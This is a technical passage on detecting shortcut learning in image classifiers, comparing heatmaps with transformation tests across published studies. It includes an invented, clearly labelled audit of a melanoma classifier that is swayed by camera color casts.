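Editing can leave artifacts, so the tester should also swap color casts within each class, giving one psoriasis photograph the cast of another. This uses the same software but doesn't introduce a cast from the wrong disease. If accuracy is 0.88 after swaps within classes and 0.35 after swaps between them, the editing did little harm and 65% of the answers in the second test matched the class that supplied the cast. With more than two classes, the tester should count how often the wrong answer is the class that supplied the property, because accuracy doesn't show which wrong class the model chose.

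*VisualFLIP* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, uses a related design in which the edit changes the correct answer, for example by adding a tiger's face to a picture when the question is how many tiger faces it contains. A model that keeps its old answer has failed to use the evidence. The benchmark keeps each edit small so that a general change in the image's appearance can't explain the result. Small edits also suit tests that swap a suspected shortcut, but in those tests the correct answer stays the same and a reliable model should keep it.

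### Which control to use first

The table ranks the controls by how strongly a clear result bears on the original network's reliance:

| Control | What a clear result rules out | What remains open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap between classes, compared with swaps within classes | Unfamiliarity or editing damage as the main cause of the errors | Which other cues the network uses | Careful editing of the test images; no training |
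| Several matched shams | General fragility to changes of that size | Unfamiliarity specific to the real transformation | A few extra test runs |
| Updated normalization statistics | If accuracy recovers: that the network needs the property | Whether it uses the property when present | One pass over unlabeled images |
| New final layer | If accuracy recovers: that the network's features lose the evidence without the property | Whether the original final layer used that evidence | About 1% of full retraining |
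| Full retraining | If accuracy recovers: that the transformation destroyed the evidence | What the original network used | A full training run for each transformation, preferably repeated |

Shams and updated statistics take so little compute that the tester can run them every time. A swap should come next whenever the tester can move the property from one image to another, as with color casts or file compression. Full retraining is worth the compute mainly when a swap is impossible. If the new network does as badly on transformed images as the original did, the original's success on intact images probably depended on something the transformation removed.

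## What heatmaps and transformation tests each catch and miss

Researchers can compare heatmaps with transformation tests fairly only if they already know which cue each network uses. The easiest way to ensure this is to plant a shortcut in the training images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* adds a white square, 5 pixels wide, to the top left corner of every training picture of a car. On test pictures with the square, the highest point fell inside it 96% of the time for a gradient-based heatmap and 100% of the time for a Grad-CAM map. Heatmaps can evidently find a small, bright cue in a fixed place, but they do worse with other cues.

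### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

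They confirmed that a network relied on the cue with what was effectively a transformation test. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the altered class, then added the cue. The score was the fraction of images that the network then moved to that class, so 90 out of 100 X-rays gave a score of 0.90. A network counted as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

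They then compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The "ideal" map in the table marks the planted cue and nothing else. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The figures are for bone age:

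| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: relying network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged images: clean network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged images: relying network and clean network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blurred backgrounds: relying network and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

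The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network ignored it, which is a false alarm. For dog breeds, the plain gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better for clean networks (0.76) than for networks that relied on the tag (0.71).

The third row represents a viewer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this viewer would not detect the problem from the maps. This holds even for the three methods with low similarity, where the two networks' maps differ, because a viewer usually has only one network and can't tell from its map that a clean network would have produced a different one.

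For the blurred background, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. This result is less certain because the paper's appendix also gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on bone age. The similarity index is also hard to interpret. In a toy task in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), heatmaps of pure random noise scored 0.97.

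### Cues that a network has to use

A network that relies on a hospital tag may also use the bones, in which case a heatmap that marks both is more accurate than the "ideal" one. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by making the rest of the picture useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels at random. Then they altered only the pictures with one of the two labels, so a network could beat guessing only by detecting the alteration.

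They used five alterations: blurring the outer part of the picture, dimming its center, shifting the hue in a vertical stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and adding a text watermark. They trained 100 networks and analyzed the 70% that classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. For each heatmap, they computed the share of the total score that fell inside the region the alteration could affect:

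share = sum of absolute scores inside the region / sum of absolute scores in the whole image

The share of a heatmap's score that falls inside the altered region should be close to 100%, whereas random scores would give a share equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers. None of the five heatmap methods consistently came close to 100%. The best was SHAP, which estimates a pixel's average contribution across many combinations of the other pixels. On average, it put 69% of the score inside regions that covered 40% of the image. Even a share of 100% would only have shown where the alteration was, without identifying the property.

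In another experiment, the researchers kept a share r of the original labels, so the birds themselves were also informative. The Shapley value is a standard rule for dividing credit. Under it, the altered region should receive at least 1.5 − r of the total if the network is nearly perfect, or at least 80% when 70% of the labels are kept. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but its scores fell as r rose, as expected, only for the watermark, not for hue, brightness, blur or noise.

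The maps also located a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. A network can learn that a missing watermark means the other class, but a heatmap has little to mark in a picture without one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognize sheep by an added patch. Grad-CAM showed no sign of this on a misclassified image without the patch, and the researchers had to trace the error back to the training images. Heatmaps may locate a missing watermark more easily if it always appears in the same position. In the textbook's experiment with cars, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in the empty corner on 92% of unmarked pictures, though the gradient-based map did so on only 56%.

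Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen heatmap method before any real analysis by training a network that has to use a known cue and checking whether the method marks that cue. For a suspected color cast, the known cue would be a color cast.

### Heatmaps that follow whatever stands out

Adebayo and colleagues' false alarms raise the question of whether heatmaps mark a tag because the network uses it or because it is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (February 2026) with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained some networks with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, others with it on half of each, and others with no watermarks. Only the first group could use the watermark to predict the class.

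For five heatmap methods, the average score inside the watermark's area was about twice the average over the whole image when a test image had the watermark, and about equal to it when it didn't, whichever way the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two groups, the watermark's value as a predictor explained only 2% to 3%. The networks trained without any watermarked images had the highest ratios.

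A network trained with watermarks on half of each class may use them to correct for the pixels they cover, so heatmaps that mark the watermarks are not necessarily wrong. But a network trained without watermarks can't have learned this correction. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, also marked the watermarks.

The researchers then reversed how the files store brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but some methods now gave the watermark less weight instead of more. The results of those methods evidently depended on the size of the pixel values.

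A second study tested lightness, a property of the whole image. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures, then measured how much of the heatmap score went to the lightness channel. Four of the five methods gave lightness more weight in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, an older method called Deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more weight in altered pictures, but only if lightness had predicted the class in training.

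Simply changing the test images exposed both shortcuts. The table gives the area under the ROC curve:

| Training images | Tested with the same link | Tested with the link broken | Tested on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark equally on cats and dogs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Dark animals and light vehicles | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Dark and light equally in both classes | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

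Breaking the link between darkness and class did more damage than removing the altered pictures, because a dark vehicle then pointed to the wrong class. Swapping a color cast between diagnoses works for the same reason.

Clark and colleagues used one type of network and the default settings of each heatmap method, so other networks or settings may do better. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more weight when it predicted the class, but the difference was far too small to notice in a single map.

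### What viewers conclude

In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible planted cues. Without a warning, people who saw only the predictions of a network that relied on a planted cue gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it a 3, so they were more doubtful but did not reject it. With a warning, the heatmap group's median was still 3.

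The median fell to 2 only in the group that had received the warning and saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. Like a transformation test, TCAV is limited to concepts that someone has thought to test.

It is also hard to tell from a heatmap which of two cues matters more. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, people looked at heatmaps for networks that could use either the picture or a caption written on it. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For taxis, the picture mattered more, but people who saw one network's heatmaps thought the caption did. Captions have sharp edges, so this fits the finding that heatmaps emphasize whatever stands out.

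Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people who saw heatmaps mentioned color less often, but they measured this as a share of all the features each person named. Color's share could have fallen only because the heatmaps prompted people to name more body parts. The researchers leave open whether the heatmaps drew attention away from color. They suggest showing measures of the whole image, such as overall brightness or contrast, next to each heatmap.

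With or without heatmaps, people overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67% of cases when it was right in 43%. They correctly predicted its answer for 79% of the pictures it got right but for fewer than half of those it got wrong, the cases an auditor most needs to foresee.

Some viewers notice the ambiguity. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), a participant who saw explanations that highlighted an animal but not the background wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation".

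### Information in heatmaps that people can't see

Cardozo and colleagues argue that heatmaps contain more evidence than these studies suggest. They replaced the human viewer with a second network, which learned to tell from a heatmap whether the network behind it relied on a planted cue:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on the cue and 100 that don't, all to recognize simple computer-generated shapes.
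2. Make Integrated Gradients maps with 70 networks of each kind, and train the second network to tell the two kinds of map apart.
3. Test it on maps of new images from the remaining 60 networks.

The score is the second network's accuracy, and 50% means that it found no usable information. The planted cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image:

| Cue | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unaffected images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unaffected images |
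|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The "unaffected" images did not contain the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the cue in these maps for the 3D shapes, yet the second network was almost always right. It also succeeded when the cue was noise covering the whole image, which has no specific location for a heatmap to mark.

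However, the cue was unknown only to an imagined viewer, since the second network had been trained on 140 networks, half of which relied on that cue. To use the method on a real classifier, an auditor would have to guess the cue, train many similar networks with and without it, and hope that their maps resemble the classifier's. The experiment also doesn't show whether a detector trained on squares would detect reliance on noise. If the clean networks' training images never contained the cue, the second network may also have detected some other effect of training on altered images. A useful control would be to train clean networks on images with the cue spread equally over all classes.

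*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less compute because it needs only three networks: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. The method divides every heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then removes what the balanced network's ranking can explain from the other two rankings and correlates what remains. A high correlation means that the audited network has shifted toward the regions that reveal the attribute.

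The correlation was about 0.9 for a ResNet-50 that learned to detect fluid around the lungs from data in which sex predicted the diagnosis, and it fell toward zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. But a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the network's features about equally well whether the training data were biased (AUC 0.92) or balanced (0.91), so that common check would have missed the difference.

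The method requires labels for the suspected attribute and images aligned so that each region shows the same body part in every patient. It still identifies only regions, not properties such as texture or color.

### What transformation tests miss

A transformation test can show that a model relies on a property only if someone thought to change that property. Adebayo and colleagues could confirm that their networks relied on the tag because they had added it themselves. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tester who knows about an artifact can compare images with and without it, but that nobody can anticipate every artifact in a real collection.

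The standard transformations can easily miss a small tag. X-rays are already gray, so grayscale conversion does nothing, and a mild blur leaves large letters readable. Patch shuffling may move the tag without damaging it. The network would then still recognize the tagged class in shuffled images, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the network relies on texture.

Rare cues are also hard to detect from average accuracy. If only 3% of the images have a tag, removing every tag can lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, even if the network relies entirely on the tag when it is present. Adding the tag to images without one is a much stronger test, but the tester has to know about the tag first.

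An ordinary transformation test also doesn't show which part of the image matters. If a network does worse on grayscale images, the important color could be in the object, the background or a colored label in the corner.

### Transforming only the object or only the background

Changing a property in just one region gives both the property and the place. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise to either the object or the background in photographs from ten everyday classes, using outlines that people had drawn. They summarized the results as relative foreground sensitivity:

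RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × the smaller of ā and 1 − ā)

Here a_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so networks can be compared even if they differ in how well they tolerate noise. If accuracy is 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, ā is 0.80 and RFS is 0.20 / (2 × 0.20) = 0.50. A negative value means background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

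RFS varied widely between networks, and adversarially trained ResNets, for example, had much lower values than ordinary ones. But the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and objects was similar on average, so the heatmaps did not show these differences.

The heatmaps also suggested which parts of the background to examine. Moayeri and colleagues picked out the images whose maps favored the object least, and found that networks used water and coasts to recognize ships, and branches and bird feeders to recognize birds. The noise test had shown only that background mattered for these classes.

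*Noise or Signal* (2020) makes a similar comparison for each image by having a network classify the original, the object on a different background, and the background alone. If the network classifies the original and the background alone correctly but misclassifies the object on the new background, it needed the original background to get that image right.

Noise damages color, texture and shape together, so a tester who wants to name the property has to use more selective changes. Suppose a network distinguishes ships from trucks with 95% accuracy on 1,000 photographs, half of each. The tester applies grayscale and blur to the object, the background or the whole image, with these invented results:

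| | Object only | Background only | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 93% | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 84% | 92% | 80% |

Removing color from the background lowers the score by 20 points, while removing it from the object lowers it by only 2. Blurring the background lowers the score by 3 points, and blurring the object lowers it by 11. The network therefore seems to rely on the background's color and the object's detail. Whole-image tests would have shown that color and detail both matter, but not which region each matters in.

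The tester can then use a heatmap to narrow down where the cue is. If the maps for ships peak in the water below the hull, the tester grays only that strip in each ship photograph, then an equally large strip of sky. If graying the water lowers accuracy on ships by 25 points and graying the sky lowers it by 2, the color of the water is the likely cue. Giving trucks a blue background would test this directly, since a network that relies on the color should start classifying them as ships. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) similarly uses heatmaps to identify regions, then intervenes on them in a trained network to see whether the network's performance changes.

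Changing only one region of an image has side effects. A colored ship on a gray background stands out more than before, and the border between color and gray traces its outline. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues point out that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, which still shows that there was a dog. Softening the border helps. As a control, the tester can apply the outline from a different photograph, which adds a similar border in the wrong place.

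The background often covers more of the picture than the object, so changing the background alters more pixels. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their test with the same total amount of noise in both regions and got similar results. With grayscale, the tester can change a part of the background as large as the object.

### Which method suits which cue

| Cue | Heatmap | Transformation test |
|---|---|---|
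| Small visible tag or watermark | Usually marks it, but may also do so when the network ignores it | Add or remove the tag; grayscale, blur and shuffling can miss it |
| Absence of a tag | Often shows nothing | Add the tag and see whether the answer changes |
| Color of one object | Marks the object, not its color | Recolor only the object |
| Texture or shape of an object | Marks the object for either cue | Weaken each separately; equal strength is hard to achieve |
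| Background | Can show which part matters | Change one property in the background only |
| Color cast or overall brightness | No particular place to mark | Swap the cast or brightness between classes |
| Blur, compression or fine grain | Unreliable, even when the cue has a location | Swap the processing between classes |
| A cue nobody suspects | May reveal it if it is visible and local | Finds it only if a transformation happens to disturb it |

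## A worked audit of a medical image classifier

This example audits a classifier that separates melanomas from harmless moles in dermoscopic photographs, which doctors take through a magnifying lens held close to the skin. The audit runs from the first suspicion to a written conclusion. The classifier and all its results are invented.

The classifier's training images came from two clinics. Clinic A, a cancer center, supplied 3,200 melanomas and 800 moles. Clinic B, a screening practice, supplied 800 melanomas and 3,200 moles. Clinic A's camera adds a yellowish cast and saves JPEGs, while Clinic B's adds a bluish cast and saves uncompressed files. A network could classify 80% of the training images correctly using the color cast alone.

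The tester collects 2,000 photographs of new patients, with 500 melanomas and 500 moles from each clinic. A classifier using only the color cast would be 50% accurate on this balanced set. Before running the test, the tester writes down the prediction that, if the network relies on the cast, it will label too many of Clinic A's photographs "melanoma" and too few of Clinic B's, and exchanging the casts will shrink or reverse that gap. The tester will treat a change of less than 3 percentage points in the share labeled melanoma as negligible.

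### The results, row by row

The hue rotation shifts colors by 20° toward yellow and keeps lightness constant. The shuffle uses a 6 × 6 grid, and the recompression saves every file as a JPEG at quality 75. The sham transformation adds brightness stripes that change the pixels about as much as grayscale does but preserve color. All figures are percentages:

| Transformation | Accuracy, Clinic A | Accuracy, Clinic B | Labeled melanoma, Clinic A | Labeled melanoma, Clinic B |
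|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 85 | 58 | 41 |
| Sham stripes | 84 | 83 | 57 | 40 |
| Grayscale | 73 | 74 | 55 | 47 |
| Hue rotation | 81 | 84 | 65 | 52 |
| Bilateral filter | 83 | 82 | 57 | 38 |
| Patch shuffle | 73 | 74 | 63 | 36 |
| Recompression | 85 | 85 | 58 | 42 |

Without any transformation, the two accuracies are nearly equal, but the network labels 58% of Clinic A's photographs melanoma and only 41% of Clinic B's. It misses 6% of the melanomas at Clinic A and 24% at Clinic B. The color cast or the file format could explain this. The lesions may also differ, since a cancer center probably sees more suspicious-looking moles and a screening practice more early melanomas.

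With **sham stripes**, accuracy falls by 2 points and the 17-point gap between the clinics stays the same. General fragility to changes of this size is therefore a poor explanation for the larger losses in other rows.

Converting the images to grayscale lowers accuracy by 13 and 11 points and shrinks the gap from 17 points to 8. Color probably contributes to both the accuracy and the gap, although gray images may disrupt the network in a way that stripes don't. The remaining gap could come from brightness, which the casts also affect, or from the lesions.

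**Hue rotation** lowers Clinic B's accuracy by only 1 point, but the network now finds 86% of the clinic's melanomas instead of 76%, and recognizes 82% of its moles instead of 94%. It labels yellower photographs as melanoma more often at both clinics, as the cast explanation predicts. But the rotation also turns brown pigment slightly olive, so this row can't separate the effect of the camera's color from that of the lesion's.

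**Bilateral filter.** The loss is only 3 points at each clinic, so the classifier doesn't need faint surface patterns for most of these images. The filter tends to preserve lines with strong contrast, so the classifier may still rely on the pigment network, a mesh of brown lines in many moles.

Patch shuffling lowers accuracy exactly as much as grayscale conversion does. This doesn't show that shape and color are equally important, because nobody matched the strength of the two operations. The gap is more informative, and it widens to 27 points, perhaps because shuffling damages the evidence from the lesion but leaves the cast intact, so more of the answers depend on the cast.

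If the network treated JPEG marks as a sign of Clinic A, recompressing Clinic B's images should have made it label more of them as melanoma. The share labeled melanoma rose by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 2, which is below the 3-point limit. This rules out a large effect of compression at this quality, but not an effect of other traces the cameras leave.

### Exchanging the casts

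The color results could still come from the camera's color cast, the color of the lesion, or both. Swapping the casts between the clinics can separate the two effects.

The tester measures each camera's color cast by photographing a gray card, which *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection* uses for color matching. Suppose the card's average RGB value is (200, 190, 152) at Clinic A and (180, 190, 190) at Clinic B. Multiplying red by 0.90 and blue by 1.25 gives Clinic A's photographs Clinic B's cast. Dividing the red and blue values in Clinic B's photographs by the same numbers gives them Clinic A's cast.

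Without access to the cameras, the tester would have to estimate the cast from the photographs. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* uses a method called Shades-of-Gray, which computes one value per color channel:

channel estimate = (average of pixel value⁶ over the image)^(1/6)

The sixth power gives bright pixels most of the weight. The correction scales the three channel estimates by a common factor, then divides each channel by its estimate to make the assumed light neutral. In a close-up, the bright pixels are mostly skin, so the estimate mixes the patient's skin color with the camera's color cast, a problem the gray card avoids.

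As a control, the tester adds a green tint that changes the pixels by the same amount but doesn't distinguish the clinics:

| Change | Accuracy, Clinic A | Accuracy, Clinic B | Labeled melanoma, Clinic A | Labeled melanoma, Clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 85 | 58 | 41 |
| Green tint | 85 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Other clinic's cast | 86 | 85 | 46 | 53 |

Exchanging the casts doesn't affect the accuracy at either clinic, but it changes the share of images labeled melanoma by 12 points at each. The cast acts like a shift in the decision threshold. With Clinic A's cast, the network misses 12% of Clinic B's melanomas instead of 24%, but it mistakes 18% of its moles for melanomas instead of 6%.

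The swap also shows how much of the gap the cast explains, assuming its effect and all other effects simply add up. The original gap is c + o = 17, where c is the part due to the cast and o is the part due to everything else. The swap reverses the cast's effect and changes the gap to 46 − 53 = −7, so o − c = −7. This gives c = 12 and o = 5.

The swap doesn't explain why grayscale reduced accuracy so much. The tester therefore grays only the lesion, and then only an equal area of surrounding skin. Accuracy falls by 10 points at both clinics with a gray lesion and by 1 point with gray skin. The loss of the lesion's color is a likely reason, but a gray lesion on colored skin is also unfamiliar to the model.

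The evidence supports this conclusion: *The camera's color cast changes the classifier's answers and accounts for most of the difference between the clinics. The classifier probably also relies on color within the lesion. We found no meaningful effect of JPEG compression at quality 75. We did not establish whether texture or shape matters more, or what causes the remaining 5-point gap.*

The developers can then check whether the network learned to use the cast because clinic and diagnosis were linked in the training data. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* runs this kind of check for age in chest X-rays. It selects training images so that age and disease are either strongly linked or unrelated, without editing any image. The developers could retrain on 800 images of each diagnosis from each clinic. If the new network's predictions no longer depend on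 the cast, the uneven training data were the likely cause.

They could also correct the color casts before training. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* advises preserving the color relationships within a lesion. Multiplying each channel by its own fixed number across all of a clinic's images largely preserves them.

### When color is a diagnostic sign

If graying the lesion lowers accuracy by 10 points, that may be a good sign in dermatology, because doctors also use color. The same loss would be worrying in a classifier of car models. DeGrave and colleagues found that all five of the classifiers they audited relied on how dark a lesion's pigment was, mostly in the way dermatologists do. They considered reliance on lighting or color balance "almost certainly undesirable". Both kinds of reliance lower accuracy in a grayscale test, so the tester has to find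 out whether the color the classifier uses comes from the pigment or from the lighting or color balance.

Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, measured how much color, texture and shape each reveal about a diagnosis. They made versions of dermoscopic images that contained only one or two of these properties:

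- For color alone, they scrambled the positions of all the pixels.
- For shape alone, they kept only the lesion's silhouette.
- For texture alone, they turned the image into a sketch and mixed patches from the lesion and the background.

Lucieri and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each version. Of the three single properties, color gave the best results. But networks trained on sketches, which combine texture and shape without color, did better than this ranking suggests. The researchers suspect that texture and shape are more informative together than either is with color.

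These results show what information is available in the images. Scrambling the pixels also preserves any color cast from the camera and roughly how much of the picture is dark, so the color-only networks may have used camera differences or the lesion's size as well as its pigment. Networks trained on the original images did badly on the altered versions. But when Lucieri and colleagues retrained only the final layer, these networks performed nearly as well on color-only images as networks trained on such images from the start. The original features evidently contained usable color information, whether or not the original final layer used it.

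The researchers also challenge the idea that a good classifier should favor shape. They trained networks on images that kept each wave's phase but randomized its strength. Accuracy fell by 6% and 12% of its original value on two sets of everyday photographs, and by 9% to 34% on four skin datasets. Wave strengths, which carry much of the color and texture, seem to matter more in dermoscopy, so pushing a skin classifier toward shape could make it ignore real evidence.

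Separating the effects of pigmentation and average color is hard, even with an image generator. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, generated skin images that varied in how irregular the pigmentation was. Increasing the irregularity raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. But the edits also changed the image's average color. For six of the classifiers, a later analysis attributed about as much of the effect to average color as to pigmentation.

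Changing only the overall color moved the score by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, depending on the classifier. At the low end of that range, a 50% probability of melanoma would rise to about 70% or fall to about 30%. At the high end, it would rise to about 92% or fall to about 8%. The images were artificial and only 128 pixels wide, so real photographs might produce different shifts.

### Acquisition settings in chest X-rays

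Camera settings have a close counterpart in radiology. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 study by Lotter for the finding that technical settings such as view position contribute heavily to networks' ability to predict race from chest X-rays. According to the title of Lotter's article, mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, which is a model's tendency to miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. The invented classifier's missed melanomas at Clinic B are a similar problem.

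*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) tested whether a chest X-ray classifier relies on view position, the direction of the beam through the body. It compared sick and healthy patients in two combinations, without editing their images. In the first, the sick patients came from the view in which the disease was common and the healthy ones from the view in which it was rare. The second reversed the views.

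The area under the ROC curve was 0.881 in the first combination and 0.656 in the second. The difference of 0.225 exceeded the limit of 0.05 they had set in advance, so they concluded that the classifier relies on view position.

That conclusion may be too strong. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, points out that the view depends heavily on the patient's condition and can reflect how severe the disease is. Very sick patients may be easier to distinguish from healthy ones whatever the view, which would also produce a difference. View position is harder to judge than a color cast because it can carry real information about a patient, but a model that depends on it may fail at a hospital that chooses views differently. Redrawing the same patient's X-ray from the other direction, as in the audit of pleural effusion classifiers, tests the effect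 of the view more directly.

Huang and colleagues did transform the input to test another suspected cue, rotated films with black corners. The difference between the two combinations was 0.046 for rotation. It was 0.051 after they filled the corners with the brightness of the film's border, so the corners were not the cause. They concluded that the classifier doesn't rely on rotation, because 0.046 is below their limit. But the 95% confidence interval reached 0.062, so the test doesn't exclude an effect above the limit.

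A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still score well at another hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the outside data can contain the same shortcut as the original data. In the skin example, the classifier would look reliable at a third clinic if that clinic also photographed most of its melanomas with a yellowish camera.

### What the audit report should state

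A reader should be able to repeat the audit and see where its conclusions stop. For the skin classifier, the main entries would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction and limit | The cast affects the label; less than 3 points is negligible |
| Operators and strengths | Every formula and setting, such as the 20° rotation, the 6 × 6 grid and the filter's two widths; JPEG quality with the program's name and version |
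| Order of preprocessing | Recompression on the full-size files, where the formats differ; everything else after resizing and before color rescaling |
| Controls | Brightness stripes, green tint, gray patch of skin, and a run with every strength set to zero |
| Results | Correct and incorrect answers for each diagnosis at each clinic, with confidence intervals |
| Patient groups | Only 60 photographs show dark skin, too few for a conclusion |
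| Properties not tested | Rulers, hair, sharpening and camera noise |

The report should include controls that failed. Rahman and colleagues first tested their method on a classifier trained to detect a blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma. The method didn't identify the veil as the main cue, so the audit was invalid by their own rule. They then found the training groups differed much more in blood vessels than in the veil. When they matched the groups on other features, the method identified the intended cue in all 16 new classifiers.

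The audit also included 18 classifiers trained with shuffled melanoma labels. Its statistical test still gave a significant positive effect in 13% of the checks on these classifiers, because it treated repeated images as independent evidence about a model. An auditor who can train such classifiers should report their results next to those of the model under test.

The make and settings of each camera or scanner also belong in the report, because without them nobody can tell whether a new clinic's images resemble the ones in the audit. Published evaluations often leave them out. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 151 imaging AI products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 5% reported machine specifications and 4% reported patient demographics.
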